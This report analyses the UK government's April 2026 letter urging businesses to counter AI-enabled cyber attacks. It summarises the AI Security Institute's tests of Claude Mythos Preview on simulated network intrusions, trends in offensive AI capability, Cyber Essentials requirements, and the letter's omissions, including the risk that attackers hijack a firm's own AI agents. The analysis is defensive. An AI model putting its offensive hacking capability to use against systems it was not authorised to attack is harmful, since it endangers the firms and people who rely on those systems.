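# Government letters to businesses on frontier AI threats: what they ask firms to change, what they leave out, and how to judge them

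## What these letters are and why governments send them

On 15 April 2026, Liz Kendall, the UK Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Dan Jarvis, the Security Minister, published an open letter to the country's business leaders about cyber attacks that use artificial intelligence. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) addressed businesses of every size and sector because, they argued, criminals will target "ordinary companies" as well as government systems and critical infrastructure. They asked businesses to take the same precautions that the government already recommended against conventional attacks.

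A new AI model prompted the letter. On 7 April the American company Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the body in Kendall's department that tests advanced AI, had judged it substantially more capable at cyberattacks than any model it had assessed before. The night before the letter came out, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI had also announced an expansion of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which the ministers took as a sign that the problem was not confined to one company.

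An advisory letter is a published or direct communication in which a public authority urges firms to act without creating a new legal duty. Joint statements by several authorities can serve the same purpose. A binding rule is a legal duty that an authority can enforce with orders, fines or other sanctions. A firm broke no law merely by disregarding the April letter, though it may already have had other legal duties.

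### Models, vulnerabilities and patches

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so the group changes every few months. These models write text and computer code. When engineers connect one to ordinary software tools, it can also run a command on a computer, read the result, and use it to choose the next command. Repeating these steps lets a model carry out some hacking as well as explain it.

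Nearly all software contains mistakes. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as reading a customer database without a password. An exploit is a way to break in using that weakness, and a patch is an update that removes it. If the software's maker finds the vulnerability first, it can release a patch, which protects customers who install it from that weakness. But the release also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the weakness and write an exploit that works on anyone who has not yet updated. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that gives security advice, describes this as a race that system owners already face, and expects AI tools to increase the volume of attacks on unpatched systems by 2027.

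If the attacker finds the weakness first, there is no patch to install, and the weakness is called a zero-day. A week after the letter, Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, told security professionals that Mythos had found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems during testing. AISI's published evaluation covers other things, so it can't be used to check that number.

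An organisation's attack surface is all the systems and accounts that an attacker can reach. A legacy system is software or equipment still in use that its maker no longer supports or its owner cannot easily update, so some of its vulnerabilities are never patched.

### The test behind the letter

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. In these exercises, testers hide a "flag" in a vulnerable system and the model has to break in to retrieve it.

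Exercises like these test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion takes many steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to complete, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The testers directed the model to attack, gave it access to the network and allowed it 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

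That network, however, had no security staff watching it and none of the defensive software that companies often run, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once it has a way in, and said it could not tell how the model would do against a well-defended one. The model failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the office-computer part, so the failure gives operators of such equipment little reassurance.

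With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to about 65%. The exact rate hardly matters for the ministers' purpose, since a single unaided run through all 32 steps is enough to show that it is possible. A later version of the same model soon did better, solving "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. By December, newer OpenAI models had broken into a simulated network with stronger protection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

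Outside experts were somewhat cautious about the April evidence. The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic* quotes Ciaran Martin, a professor at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, who compared Mythos to a striker who scores brilliantly against teams without a goalkeeper. The security technologist Bruce Schneier thought that early claims risked overstating the immediate threat, though he also wanted organisations to review their defences. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch. This is evidence against panicking, but it doesn't weaken the case for patching.

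### Do capabilities double every four months?

Kendall and Jarvis also wrote that, by the AI Security Institute's assessment, frontier model capabilities were doubling every 4 months, compared with every 8 months previously. Capabilities have no natural unit, so the meaning of this claim depends on what was measured. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May after the letter, explains what doubled.

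AISI measures a time horizon. It gives models a set of hacking tasks, estimates how long a human expert would need for each (it timed experts on over a third of them and relied on estimates for the rest), and works out the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that length was 16 minutes, with a deliberately tight limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI then fits an exponential curve through the best models of each period. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows over *t* months by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*), which makes the growth over a year quite sensitive to *d*:

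| Estimate | Tasks and reliability | Doubling time | Growth over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, November 2025 | cyber, 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AI Security Institute, February 2026 | cyber, 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| AI Security Institute, from METR's data without Mythos | software engineering, 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| The same with Mythos | software engineering, 80% | 4.0 months | 8 times |

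The "8 months previously" is AISI's own figure, but the "4 months" doesn't quite match AISI's cyber estimate of 4.7 months, which stays between 4.1 and 5.0 when any single model is left out. The publication's only figure of exactly 4 months comes from AISI's analysis of data from METR, a research non-profit that times software engineering tasks, which are related to hacking but broader. The ministers may have rounded down or used an estimate that AISI had not published. In an independent study, summarised in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research estimated doubling times of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019.

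These caveats don't make the claim alarmist. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the 4.7-month trend, and AISI did not know whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI's tasks had also become too short to find Mythos Preview's limit, since only six take an expert eight hours or more and the model solved all six every time. The letter is less precise when it uses the word "capabilities". A doubled time horizon means that a model can complete tasks twice as long, on undefended practice systems and at a stated reliability, not that there will be twice as many attacks or twice the damage. A director who repeats the sentence to a board should probably say which is meant.

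### Why write to firms at all

The most obvious purpose of these letters is to inform businesses. Most firms could not try Mythos Preview, and few boards read technical evaluations. Informing them is somewhat urgent because restricted abilities do not stay restricted for long. The AI Security Institute found that an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run without the developer's controls) trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025.

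Kendall and Jarvis also wanted to involve business leaders, whom they told not to hand the matter to the IT team and forget about it. A notice to security staff would have been enough if the only aim were to inform, though The Record pointed out that they had heard the advice for years. A security manager who has repeatedly failed to get money to replace an old server can show the finance director a minister's letter. This may well be the most practical use of such letters.

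They also prepare the ground for regulation. The ministers mentioned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, which will tighten the rules for essential services. A week later, Jarvis gave a speech in which he described basic precautions as "no longer optional", though his statement imposed no duty on companies, and announced a pledge that large companies could sign publicly. He also said that government sets the standard, shares intelligence and provides guidance, but cannot take an organisation's decisions for it.

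Governments also send letters because they want to be seen acting. Much of the April letter praises AISI, the NCSC and the government's plans, which does not make a reader's network safer. Letters are also quick to produce. This one appeared eight days after Anthropic's announcement, whereas the government was still promising to pass the Bill in 10 Downing Street's press release of 1 December, *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The National Cyber Action Plan, which ministers had promised "shortly" in April, was by then due on 9 December. A weak measure that is ready may be better than a strong one that is not, but the existence of a letter is poor evidence that anything else has happened.

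A letter's content and force also depend on who sends it. Ministers can address the whole economy and get a chief executive's attention, but they speak in general terms and have no inspectors to follow up. A security agency such as the NCSC sees actual incidents and can name the tools and weaknesses involved, but it offers only advice, mostly for people who run systems. Sector regulators write to the firms they supervise. Their letters may not add new duties either, but regulators can enforce the rules that already apply.

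### The main communications, October 2025 to December 2026

- October 2025: the NCSC reports 204 "nationally significant" attacks in a year, up from 89, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*.
- 15 April 2026: Kendall and Jarvis publish their open letter, and NCSC chief executive Richard Horne a companion blog post.
- 21 April 2026: Horne still counts four such incidents a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026).
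- 22 April 2026: Jarvis announces £90 million for cyber resilience and the Cyber Resilience Pledge.
- June 2026: the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warns of change within months, as Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, recalls.
- 3 November 2026: the NCSC publishes its annual review and calls for urgent investment, in the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026).
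- 24 November 2026: the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), advice on attacks by AI agents.
- 30 November 2026: the Prime Minister tells a Commons committee that AI enabled an attack on a government department.
- 1 December 2026: the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all organisations.
- 3 December 2026: the NCSC urges some organisations to adopt stronger encryption, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*.
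- 9 December 2026: the date that 10 Downing Street set for the National Cyber Action Plan.

### November 2026

At the start of November, officials could point to a large number of newly discovered vulnerabilities, but Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen one. According to the NCSC's account in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, attackers had been using "agentic offensive frameworks" since September. These programs were written for authorised security testing and let an AI model operate hacking tools. They are cheap and fast, and can run without pause. They also generate a lot of noticeable activity, which makes them easy to detect for now, and the NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new.

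Two days after that warning, on the evening of Thursday 26 November, a cyber attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. The department took its online pension and benefit services down as a precaution. Payments continued, and the department reported no evidence of data loss. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the House of Commons Liaison Committee that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated an attack with AI tools (LBC, *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*). He added that the government was confirming it.

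His own office was more careful and wrote only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that the government had not said which agency made the assessment, or whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* rightly warns against mistaking the assessment for a completed forensic finding. Speed alone is weak evidence because ordinary automated attack scripts are fast too.

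Burnham also told the committee that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He repeated the claim on 3 December, but without the word "AI-assisted" in the remarks LBC quotes. He gave no count either time. *Burnham, saldırıyı doğruladı* (2026), an article on the Turkish news site Anlatılanın Ötesi, reports that he referred to NCSC data, which is plausible but thin support for such a serious claim.

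The two versions are very different claims. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and gave support in 337 cases, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. At that rate, six months would bring about 900 reports and 170 supported cases. Exceeding those totals in a single month would be extraordinary, and the NCSC would probably not have called it just "a marked rise". The AI-assisted version is much easier to believe, since the NCSC dates the rise only from September and there may have been very few such cases in the earlier months. Investigators may also have found more cases partly because they had learned what to look for.

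## What the UK letter of April 2026 asks firms to do

The attackers the NCSC observed in November were exploiting old weaknesses, and Kendall and Jarvis had recommended old precautions in April. The ministers set these out in three numbered steps: take cyber security seriously at the top of the organisation, get a Cyber Essentials certificate, and follow the NCSC's advice. The steps contain ten requests, which range from filling in a form to committing to years of work.

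### What boards should do

Kendall and Jarvis asked any board that had not recently discussed cyber risk to do so at its next meeting, and regularly after that. For next steps, they referred directors to the UK Government's voluntary *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025), which lists 22 actions under five principles: risk management; strategy; people; incident planning, response and recovery; and assurance and oversight.

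Sixteen of the 22 actions involve "gaining assurance", which means getting confirmation, often through an audit or outside review, that staff have done something and that it works. Directors don't need to understand firewalls, but they do have to ask for evidence that, for example, staff have identified the systems the business cannot do without, someone regularly assesses suppliers, and spending matches the risks. Directors themselves have to decide how much cyber risk the firm will accept, take training, and make one executive and one non-executive director responsible for the subject.

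Only two of the Code's actions have a fixed frequency. The firm should rehearse its incident plan at least once a year, and the board should require a formal report at least every quarter. A board can meet the letter's most specific request by putting cyber security on its next agenda, but it would still have most of the Code left to carry out.

The government's advice is not quite clear on whether small firms should use the Code. In the letter, the ministers urge "you and your board" to use it, with no exception for size. In a summary the government added to the letter's web page a week later, Kendall and Jarvis recommend the Code only to "larger businesses". The summary is probably the better guide, since the government designed the Code for medium and large organisations and asks small ones only to try to apply its principles.

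Kendall and Jarvis also asked firms to plan and rehearse their response to a significant incident, and to consider how insurance could help them recover. They did not explain what a good rehearsal involves, but the Code gives a little more guidance. The exercise should include relevant outsiders as well as staff, and the firm should use what it learns to correct its plan and risk assessment.

### A first step for small firms

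The ministers pointed smaller businesses to the Cyber Action Toolkit, a free online service from the NCSC. It gives sole traders and small firms short tasks suited to their circumstances, starting with those that bring the most benefit for the least effort. Users move through three levels, Foundation, Improver and Enhanced, according to the launch announcement in the Painting and Decorating Association's *Small businesses to receive cyber security boost with new toolkit from experts*.

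The NCSC's *Motivating small organisations to take action* lists the problems with earlier guidance that led to this design. The guidance reached too few small organisations, they struggled to find the parts relevant to them, and those that found them were often no better able to act. The Toolkit is only a starting point, and a firm can't use it to prove anything to a customer. Ministers had already recommended it to small firms five months before the April letter, in the UK Government's *Ministerial letter on cyber security to small businesses* (2025), with Cyber Essentials as the next stage.

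### The five controls of Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials certifies that an organisation has a basic set of technical protections. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), the scheme's rulebook, groups the requirements under five controls:

- Firewalls block uninvited connections from the internet. The firm changes the administrator passwords that came with the equipment, and an authorised person approves and documents each rule that lets traffic in.
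- Secure configuration means removing accounts and software that nobody needs, changing default passwords, and limiting how often someone can guess the code that unlocks a device.
- Security update management means running only software that its maker still supports, switching on automatic updates where possible, and installing important patches on time.
- User access control gives people only the access their work requires. Administrators use a separate account for administration and do not read email or browse the web with it. Staff log in to cloud services with multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of the password, such as a code on a phone.
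- Malware protection means either running anti-malware software or letting devices run approved applications only.

The deadline for patches is probably the most important detail, because AI reduces the time attackers need to turn a published patch into an exploit. A firm has 14 days from an update's release to install it if the maker describes the vulnerabilities it fixes as critical or high risk, if any of them scores 7 or more on a standard ten-point severity scale, or if the maker gives no information about severity. The NCSC says a longer period would be a serious security risk and a shorter one might not be practical. *Two answers now fail Cyber Essentials outright* (Heaton, 2026) points out that the rule has been in the scheme for years, so the NCSC did not choose 14 days with Mythos in mind.

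The rule for legacy systems is stricter. Once the maker stops supporting a piece of software, the firm must remove it or move it to a separate part of the network that exchanges no traffic with the internet. This may well be the scheme's hardest requirement for a manufacturer whose machines run on an old version of Windows.

Cyber Essentials does not require backups. The NCSC highly recommends them, but a firm with none can still pass. The omission is awkward because Kendall and Jarvis name missing backups in their letter among the simple weaknesses behind most successful attacks, then immediately recommend Cyber Essentials. A firm that wants to recover from ransomware (malicious software that locks up files until the victim pays) has to arrange its backups separately. The rules also exclude the custom-built parts of a firm's web applications, for which the NCSC recommends careful development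 and testing instead.

### How certification works and what it costs

IASME runs the Cyber Essentials scheme for the NCSC and manages a network of more than 400 cyber security companies that advise and certify firms. According to the overview in the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials*, a firm registers with IASME, pays, and completes a questionnaire. A board member signs the answers and an assessor marks them, but nobody tests the firm's systems. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, includes testing, and its price depends on the size and complexity of the firm's network.

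Twelve days after the letter, the marking became stricter. A firm that opens an assessment now fails outright if it misses the 14-day deadline, or if it has not switched on multi-factor authentication for a cloud service that offers it, even at extra cost. Assessors used to treat these as shortcomings to fix. The change was unrelated to Mythos. IASME's *Important Update* (2026) announced it on 12 February, nearly two months before Anthropic announced the model, and attributed the yearly revision to audits, investigations of breaches and feedback. Kendall and Jarvis did not mention the change. Firms that had opened an account by 26 April had six months to certify under the old version, so a business that acted on the letter at once could still choose the easier test.

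IASME had also caught a small number of firms cheating at the Plus level by updating only the devices the testers had picked. Now, when a firm fails its first test, the assessor rechecks those devices and tests a new random sample. A firm that fails again loses its basic certificate as well.

The fee for the basic level depends on the number of employees. URM's *How much does it cost for a basic Level Cyber Essentials assessment?* gives these prices for May 2025, before VAT:

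| Employees | Fee | Fee after the 75% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | £320 | £80 |
| 10 to 49 | £440 | £110 |
| 50 to 249 | £500 | £125 |
| 250 or more | £600 | not eligible |

The discount, introduced in November 2026, is for small and medium-sized firms that have not held a certificate in the last four years. LBC's *‘Vulnerable’ SMEs to get discount on Government-backed cyber security scheme* reports discounted prices of £80 to £125. These are exactly a quarter of £320 and £500, so the older price list probably still holds. The funding should cover about 6,000 firms. The offer ends in March 2027, or earlier if the £2.4 million runs out, according to techUK's *Government launches package to support SMEs with cyber resilience* (2026). The techUK article also describes a £7 million grant for free certificates and advice for selected suppliers of the large companies that have signed the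 Cyber Resilience Pledge.

Kendall and Jarvis wrote that certification is "neither expensive nor difficult" for most businesses. This is true of the fee, but a firm may have to spend far more on replacing unsupported equipment or upgrading its cloud subscriptions. Krause, in *Cyber Essentials update could put your public sector contracts at risk*, agrees that multi-factor authentication is a straightforward project for most organisations. He has assessed firms for the scheme since 2017, and the exceptions he describes are workplaces where people share computers, such as a station operations room where staff need information within seconds, or a charity with hundreds of shops and volunteers on short shifts. Krause runs a company that sells assessments, which gives him some interest in making them sound demanding, but his examples are plausible.

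Small organisations also get the free insurance that the ministers mentioned, if their turnover is below £20 million and the certificate covers the whole organisation. The policy includes round-the-clock technical, legal and crisis support, which may help a small firm more than the payout. TechForce (2024), a certification body, put the cover at £25,000 in its price list. Entrepreneur UK's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* puts the average cost of a significant attack at £195,000, about eight times as much. The cover may have changed since 2024, and a small firm would probably lose less than the average, but relying on this policy alone would be unwise.

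### Suppliers and large organisations

Attackers often reach a company through its suppliers, so Kendall and Jarvis suggested that firms "look to embed" the Cyber Essentials requirements across their supply chains. A buyer can require the certificate in its contracts and check each supplier in IASME's public search. The certificate describes which part of the organisation was assessed and lists the legal entities included, but IASME does not publish what the supplier left out. The certificate also reflects the supplier's controls on the day of issue, although a director must now sign a statement accepting responsibility for maintaining them afterwards.

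Firms that outsource their IT can also mistake their provider's badge for their own certification. In December 2026 the NCSC and IASME introduced a badge for managed IT services that assessors have checked against Cyber Essentials. KBY Technologies' *Cyber Essentials Compatible Managed Service* explains that the badge covers one named service and does not certify the customer who buys it.

For large organisations, the ministers added the Cyber Assessment Framework, a much more demanding standard. While Cyber Essentials prescribes specific measures, such as the 14-day deadline, the Framework describes results that an organisation should achieve. It groups these under four objectives: managing security risk, protecting against attacks, detecting them, and limiting their impact. The organisation or an auditor judges how far it has achieved each result. This allows for differences between organisations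 such as a power station and a bank, but it takes expertise and a lot of time.

The NCSC counts the Framework among the tools that support cyber regulation and has linked an independent audit scheme to it. Some large companies will therefore already know it from their regulators. Kendall and Jarvis did not tell the others what counts as "large" or whether the whole business should meet the standard. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the NCSC is trying to make the Framework easier to use and is working on a clearer path to it from the Toolkit through Cyber Essentials.

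### NCSC advice and Early Warning

"Follow NCSC advice" is the most open-ended of the ten requests because the advice keeps changing, so a director who agreed to it in April also agreed to follow advice that had not yet been published. After the letter, the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* told organisations to get ready for a wave of patches. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* lists five urgent steps, including exposing fewer systems to the internet and patching faster.

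Early Warning is much more definite. The free NCSC service tells organisations about possible attacks on their networks. To join, a firm registers its internet addresses and domain names and says who should receive alerts. The NCSC compares those addresses and domains with reports of suspicious activity from many sources, and alerts the firm when something matches, such as a sign that one of its computers is infected. The service cannot warn about systems the firm forgot to list or attacks that none of the NCSC's sources noticed.

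A firm that signs up also needs someone to read the alerts. techUK reports that the NCSC matched and sent over 50 million events in twelve months, and that membership rose by 52%. Burges Salmon's *Security Minister urges UK businesses to strengthen cyber resilience* put membership at over 13,000 organisations in October 2025. If the rise started from about that figure, some 20,000 members received an average of 2,500 events each. Large networks presumably account for most of them, but before signing up, even a medium-sized firm should decide who will deal with the alerts.

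### How firm are the requests?

The ministers introduced all three steps with "we are asking", but the rest of the wording varies a good deal. The last column of the table shows what a firm would still have to do if it was already doing what the ministers asked when the letter arrived.

| Request | Who should act | Wording | Deadline | Can an outsider see it? | Left to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
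| Discuss cyber risk at the board | Boards that have not done so recently | "do so" | Next meeting, then "regularly" | No | Nothing |
| Cyber Governance Code | All boards in the letter, larger businesses in the summary | "urge" | None | No | Add the AI threat to the risk assessment |
| Cyber Action Toolkit | Smaller businesses | "should also use" | None | No | Move up a level |
| Plan and rehearse for an incident | All | "should" | None | No | Repeat the exercise each year |
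| Consider insurance | All | "including consideration of" | None | No | Nothing |
| Cyber Essentials | All | "Get the basics right with" | None | Yes, in the public search | Pass the stricter marking at renewal |
| Cyber Essentials for suppliers | All | "should also look to embed" | None | Partly, through suppliers' certificates | Check that suppliers renew |
| Cyber Assessment Framework | Large organisations | "should use" | None | Rarely, though a regulator may | Nothing |
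| NCSC advice | All | "Follow" | None | No | Keep up with new advice |
| Early Warning | All | "sign up to" | None | Only the NCSC | Keep the list of addresses current |

The letter's only deadline is for its easiest request, a conversation at the next board meeting. Its instructions also tend to be plainer for the cheaper measures. Kendall and Jarvis told firms to sign up to Early Warning, which is free, but only to "look to" bring in Cyber Essentials among their suppliers, though that might do far more for the economy as a whole. The softer wording is understandable in a letter to every business, since few small firms can dictate terms to their suppliers. But large companies can, and the ministers could have asked more of them.

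Firms that already complied had little left to do, and most of it was upkeep they had to do anyway. The letter was therefore mainly useful to firms that had fallen behind. Those firms should read the letter itself, because the web page summary leaves out the incident plan, insurance and the Cyber Assessment Framework.

### What had changed since October 2025

Six months earlier, ministers had written to the chief executives and chairs of the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London stock market. Bloomberg Government's *UK Warns CEOs of Cyber Threat After 50% Spike in Big Attacks* (2025) connects that letter with a series of attacks on companies such as Jaguar Land Rover and Marks and Spencer. Kendall and Jarvis were among the six people who signed the UK Government's *Ministerial letter on cyber security* (2025), together with the Chancellor, the Business Secretary and the heads of the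 NCSC and the National Crime Agency. None of its three requests concerned AI, and the signatories did not mention AI anywhere else in the letter. This makes it a useful baseline for what the AI threat added:

| Request | October 2025, to leading companies | April 2026, to all businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Board discussion | Make cyber risk a "Board-level priority" | Discuss it at the next meeting, then regularly |
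| Cyber Governance Code | "urge", and all board members should take the free training | "urge", with no mention of the training |
| Incident plan | Plan how to keep operating and rebuild after a "destructive" incident | Plan how to respond to a "significant" incident |
| Insurance | No request | Consider it |
| Cyber Action Toolkit | No request | Smaller businesses should use it |
| Cyber Essentials in the firm itself | Implement the technical controls | Get certified |
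| Cyber Essentials for suppliers | "we ask you to embed" | "should also look to embed" |
| Cyber Assessment Framework | "can also be used" for the most critical services | Large organisations "should use" it |
| NCSC advice in general | No request | Follow it |
| Early Warning | "strongly advise" the firm and its suppliers to register | Sign up, with no mention of suppliers |
| Reply | Confirm receipt and name a senior contact | None |

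In April, ministers cited the AI threat as a new reason to write and addressed a much larger audience, but they added almost nothing to the measures in their October letter. Insurance, NCSC advice in general and the timing of the board discussion were new, and none of them is specific to AI. The Toolkit was missing from the October letter only because ministers recommended it separately to small firms in November. A FTSE 350 company that had done everything the October letter asked still had to get its controls certified, look at its insurance, and perhaps apply the Cyber Assessment Framework more widely.

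In some respects the April letter was weaker than the October one. It turned the request about suppliers into a suggestion, and dropped the advice to get them onto Early Warning and the training for directors. The ministers also became vaguer about the benefits of Cyber Essentials. In October they wrote that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. In April they wrote that such organisations were "significantly less likely to suffer a damaging cyber incident", which is a different statement, because firms can suffer an incident without claiming on their insurance.

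Medium-sized firms probably gained the most from the April letter, because many of them were not the intended readers of either earlier letter. One was for the FTSE 350, which few of them belong to, and the November letter was for small businesses.

The April letter was addressed to a wider audience but, unlike the October letter, did not ask for a reply. The October recipients had to confirm receipt and name a senior contact, which gave the government a list of companies to follow up. Officials could hardly have handled a reply from every business in the country, but they could have asked large companies for one again or set up a simple online form. Without either, they had no direct way of knowing which firms had read the letter.

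## What the letter does not ask, and whether the basics are enough

A reply was only one of the things that Kendall and Jarvis could have asked for and did not. These are the main omissions, each with the passage in the letter that comes closest to it:

| Not requested | Closest passage in the letter |
|---|---|
| A completion date | Discuss cyber risk at the next board meeting, and plan for rapid AI progress "over the next year" |
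| A reply or proof of action | None, though Cyber Essentials leaves a public record |
| A budget | For most businesses, certification is "neither expensive nor difficult" |
| Faster patching | "Outdated software" appears in a list of simple weaknesses |
| Removal of legacy systems | The same two words |
| AI tools for defence | A mention of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, with no suggestion that firms apply |
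| Limits on the firm's own AI agents | None |
| Changes by software makers or AI developers | None, though their leaders are among the "business leaders" the ministers address |

Certified firms have to patch within 14 days and deal with unsupported software. The letter's omission of these two steps therefore matters most to firms that read it but don't get certified, and to firms that need to act faster than the scheme requires.

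### Dates, proof and money

Ministers probably set no completion date because no single date would suit both a sole trader and a bank, and because they could not have enforced one. But they told readers to expect AI capabilities to grow rapidly over the next year, so they could have asked firms to finish the basics within that year. A board can put the work off until next spring without going against the letter, and by then, at the rate the ministers give, models could complete hacking tasks eight times as long.

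Asking for proof would have created paperwork for both firms and officials. But without proof, the government doesn't know whether firms have done what the letter asks. The omission also slightly disadvantages some directors, because having to sign a form would have given them a reason to demand a clear answer from their own staff.

The letter does not ask firms to set money aside for security. Ministers could hardly have named a sum, because the right budget varies so much between firms. They also wanted to persuade readers that certification is cheap, and a request for spending would have undercut this. Yet lack of money is often the reason a firm still has the problem. In November, the NCSC's Richard Horne said that far too many organisations had got away with "doing tech on the cheap" for decades, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure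 within two years*. Firms cannot make up for decades of underspending with the price of a certificate. A security manager can use the letter to show the finance director that the threat is urgent, but its only remark about cost is that the basics are inexpensive, which a reluctant finance director can cite as a reason not to spend more.

### Patching and old equipment

Kendall and Jarvis may have avoided asking for faster patching because it would have contradicted their message that the usual measures still apply. Hurried updates also sometimes break things. But OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026) records that the NCSC warned of a wave of patches less than three weeks later. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in December the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in internet-connected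 systems "within hours, not days". A firm can therefore take two weeks to deal with a vulnerability that the NCSC wants dealt with the same day and still hold a valid certificate.

Legacy systems are harder to address in a short letter. Replacing them is slow and expensive, and some run machinery that the firm can't easily stop. Ministers who wanted to sound encouraging had a good reason to leave them out. But the omission matters because AI makes it easier to look for weaknesses that nobody will ever patch. ITPro notes that the problem is especially bad in critical sectors such as energy, where many older systems were never designed to connect to the internet.

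By December the NCSC's advice was much blunter. Haigh told organisations to replace or disconnect any internet-facing system they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that attackers may already have compromised it, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). A director who had read only the April letter would not have known that replacing an old server was this urgent.

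### AI in the firm's own hands

According to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'*, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to a handful of large software companies, so ministers could hardly have told firms to use it. They would also have been wary of recommending commercial products. A tool that finds hundreds of weaknesses does little for a firm that has not fixed the ones it already knows about. Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* reports similar concerns about "Cyber Shield", the NCSC's proposed national defence system built on AI agents. Kevin Marriott of the company Immersive asked whether anyone would act on the findings of a large-scale scanner or whether they would "disappear into the abyss". Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warned that AI cannot make up for unpatched systems or unclear responsibilities.

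These are good reasons not to put AI tools first, but weaker reasons not to mention them. In October 2025 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, predicted a divide between organisations that can use AI for defence and a "whole swathe of the economy" that can't and will suffer for it, according to The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*. Six months later, ministers wrote to the whole economy without explaining how firms that can't use AI for defence could become able to.

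The letter also does not mention the AI that firms already use. An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as reading email, searching a database or changing files. If a firm gives an agent broad access, an attacker who can influence the agent gains that access too. The NCSC had already judged that the spread of AI systems across the country's technology "almost certainly" gives attackers a larger attack surface. Ministers could have recommended the existing AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, which covers secure development and deployment. Security On Screen's *UK critical systems at increased risk from ‘digital divide’* describes the code.

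The letter probably leaves out AI agents to keep the focus on criminals, so a firm could meet all ten requests and still give an agent the finance director's password. In Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*, Cynthia Overby of Rocket Software says that almost half of employees use AI tools their employer has not approved, and that a third have shared company research or datasets with them. She names no source for these figures and works for a software vendor, but even half those rates would be a serious problem.

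### "The same cyber hygiene measures"

Kendall and Jarvis began their letter by saying that the threat is changing "and the way we respond must change with it". A few paragraphs later they wrote that the steps against AI-driven threats "are the same cyber hygiene measures recommended for traditional cyber threats". Both statements can be true if firms need to take the same measures more quickly and thoroughly. But the ministers never quite said so, and a director could easily conclude that doing the basics is enough.

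The case for the basics starts with the familiar ways most attackers get in. ITPro reports that, in the NCSC's figures for the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents among large organisations began in one of four ways: exploitation of public-facing applications, phishing (messages that trick people into giving something away), misuse of valid accounts, and exploitation of remote services. Horne said in November that AI had not created new ways to attack. It lets attackers find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale.

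That figure doesn't mean the basics would have prevented 88% of the incidents. A public-facing application can have a zero-day, and a well-made phishing message sometimes fools careful people. The period also ended just before the NCSC saw the rise in attacks by AI agents.

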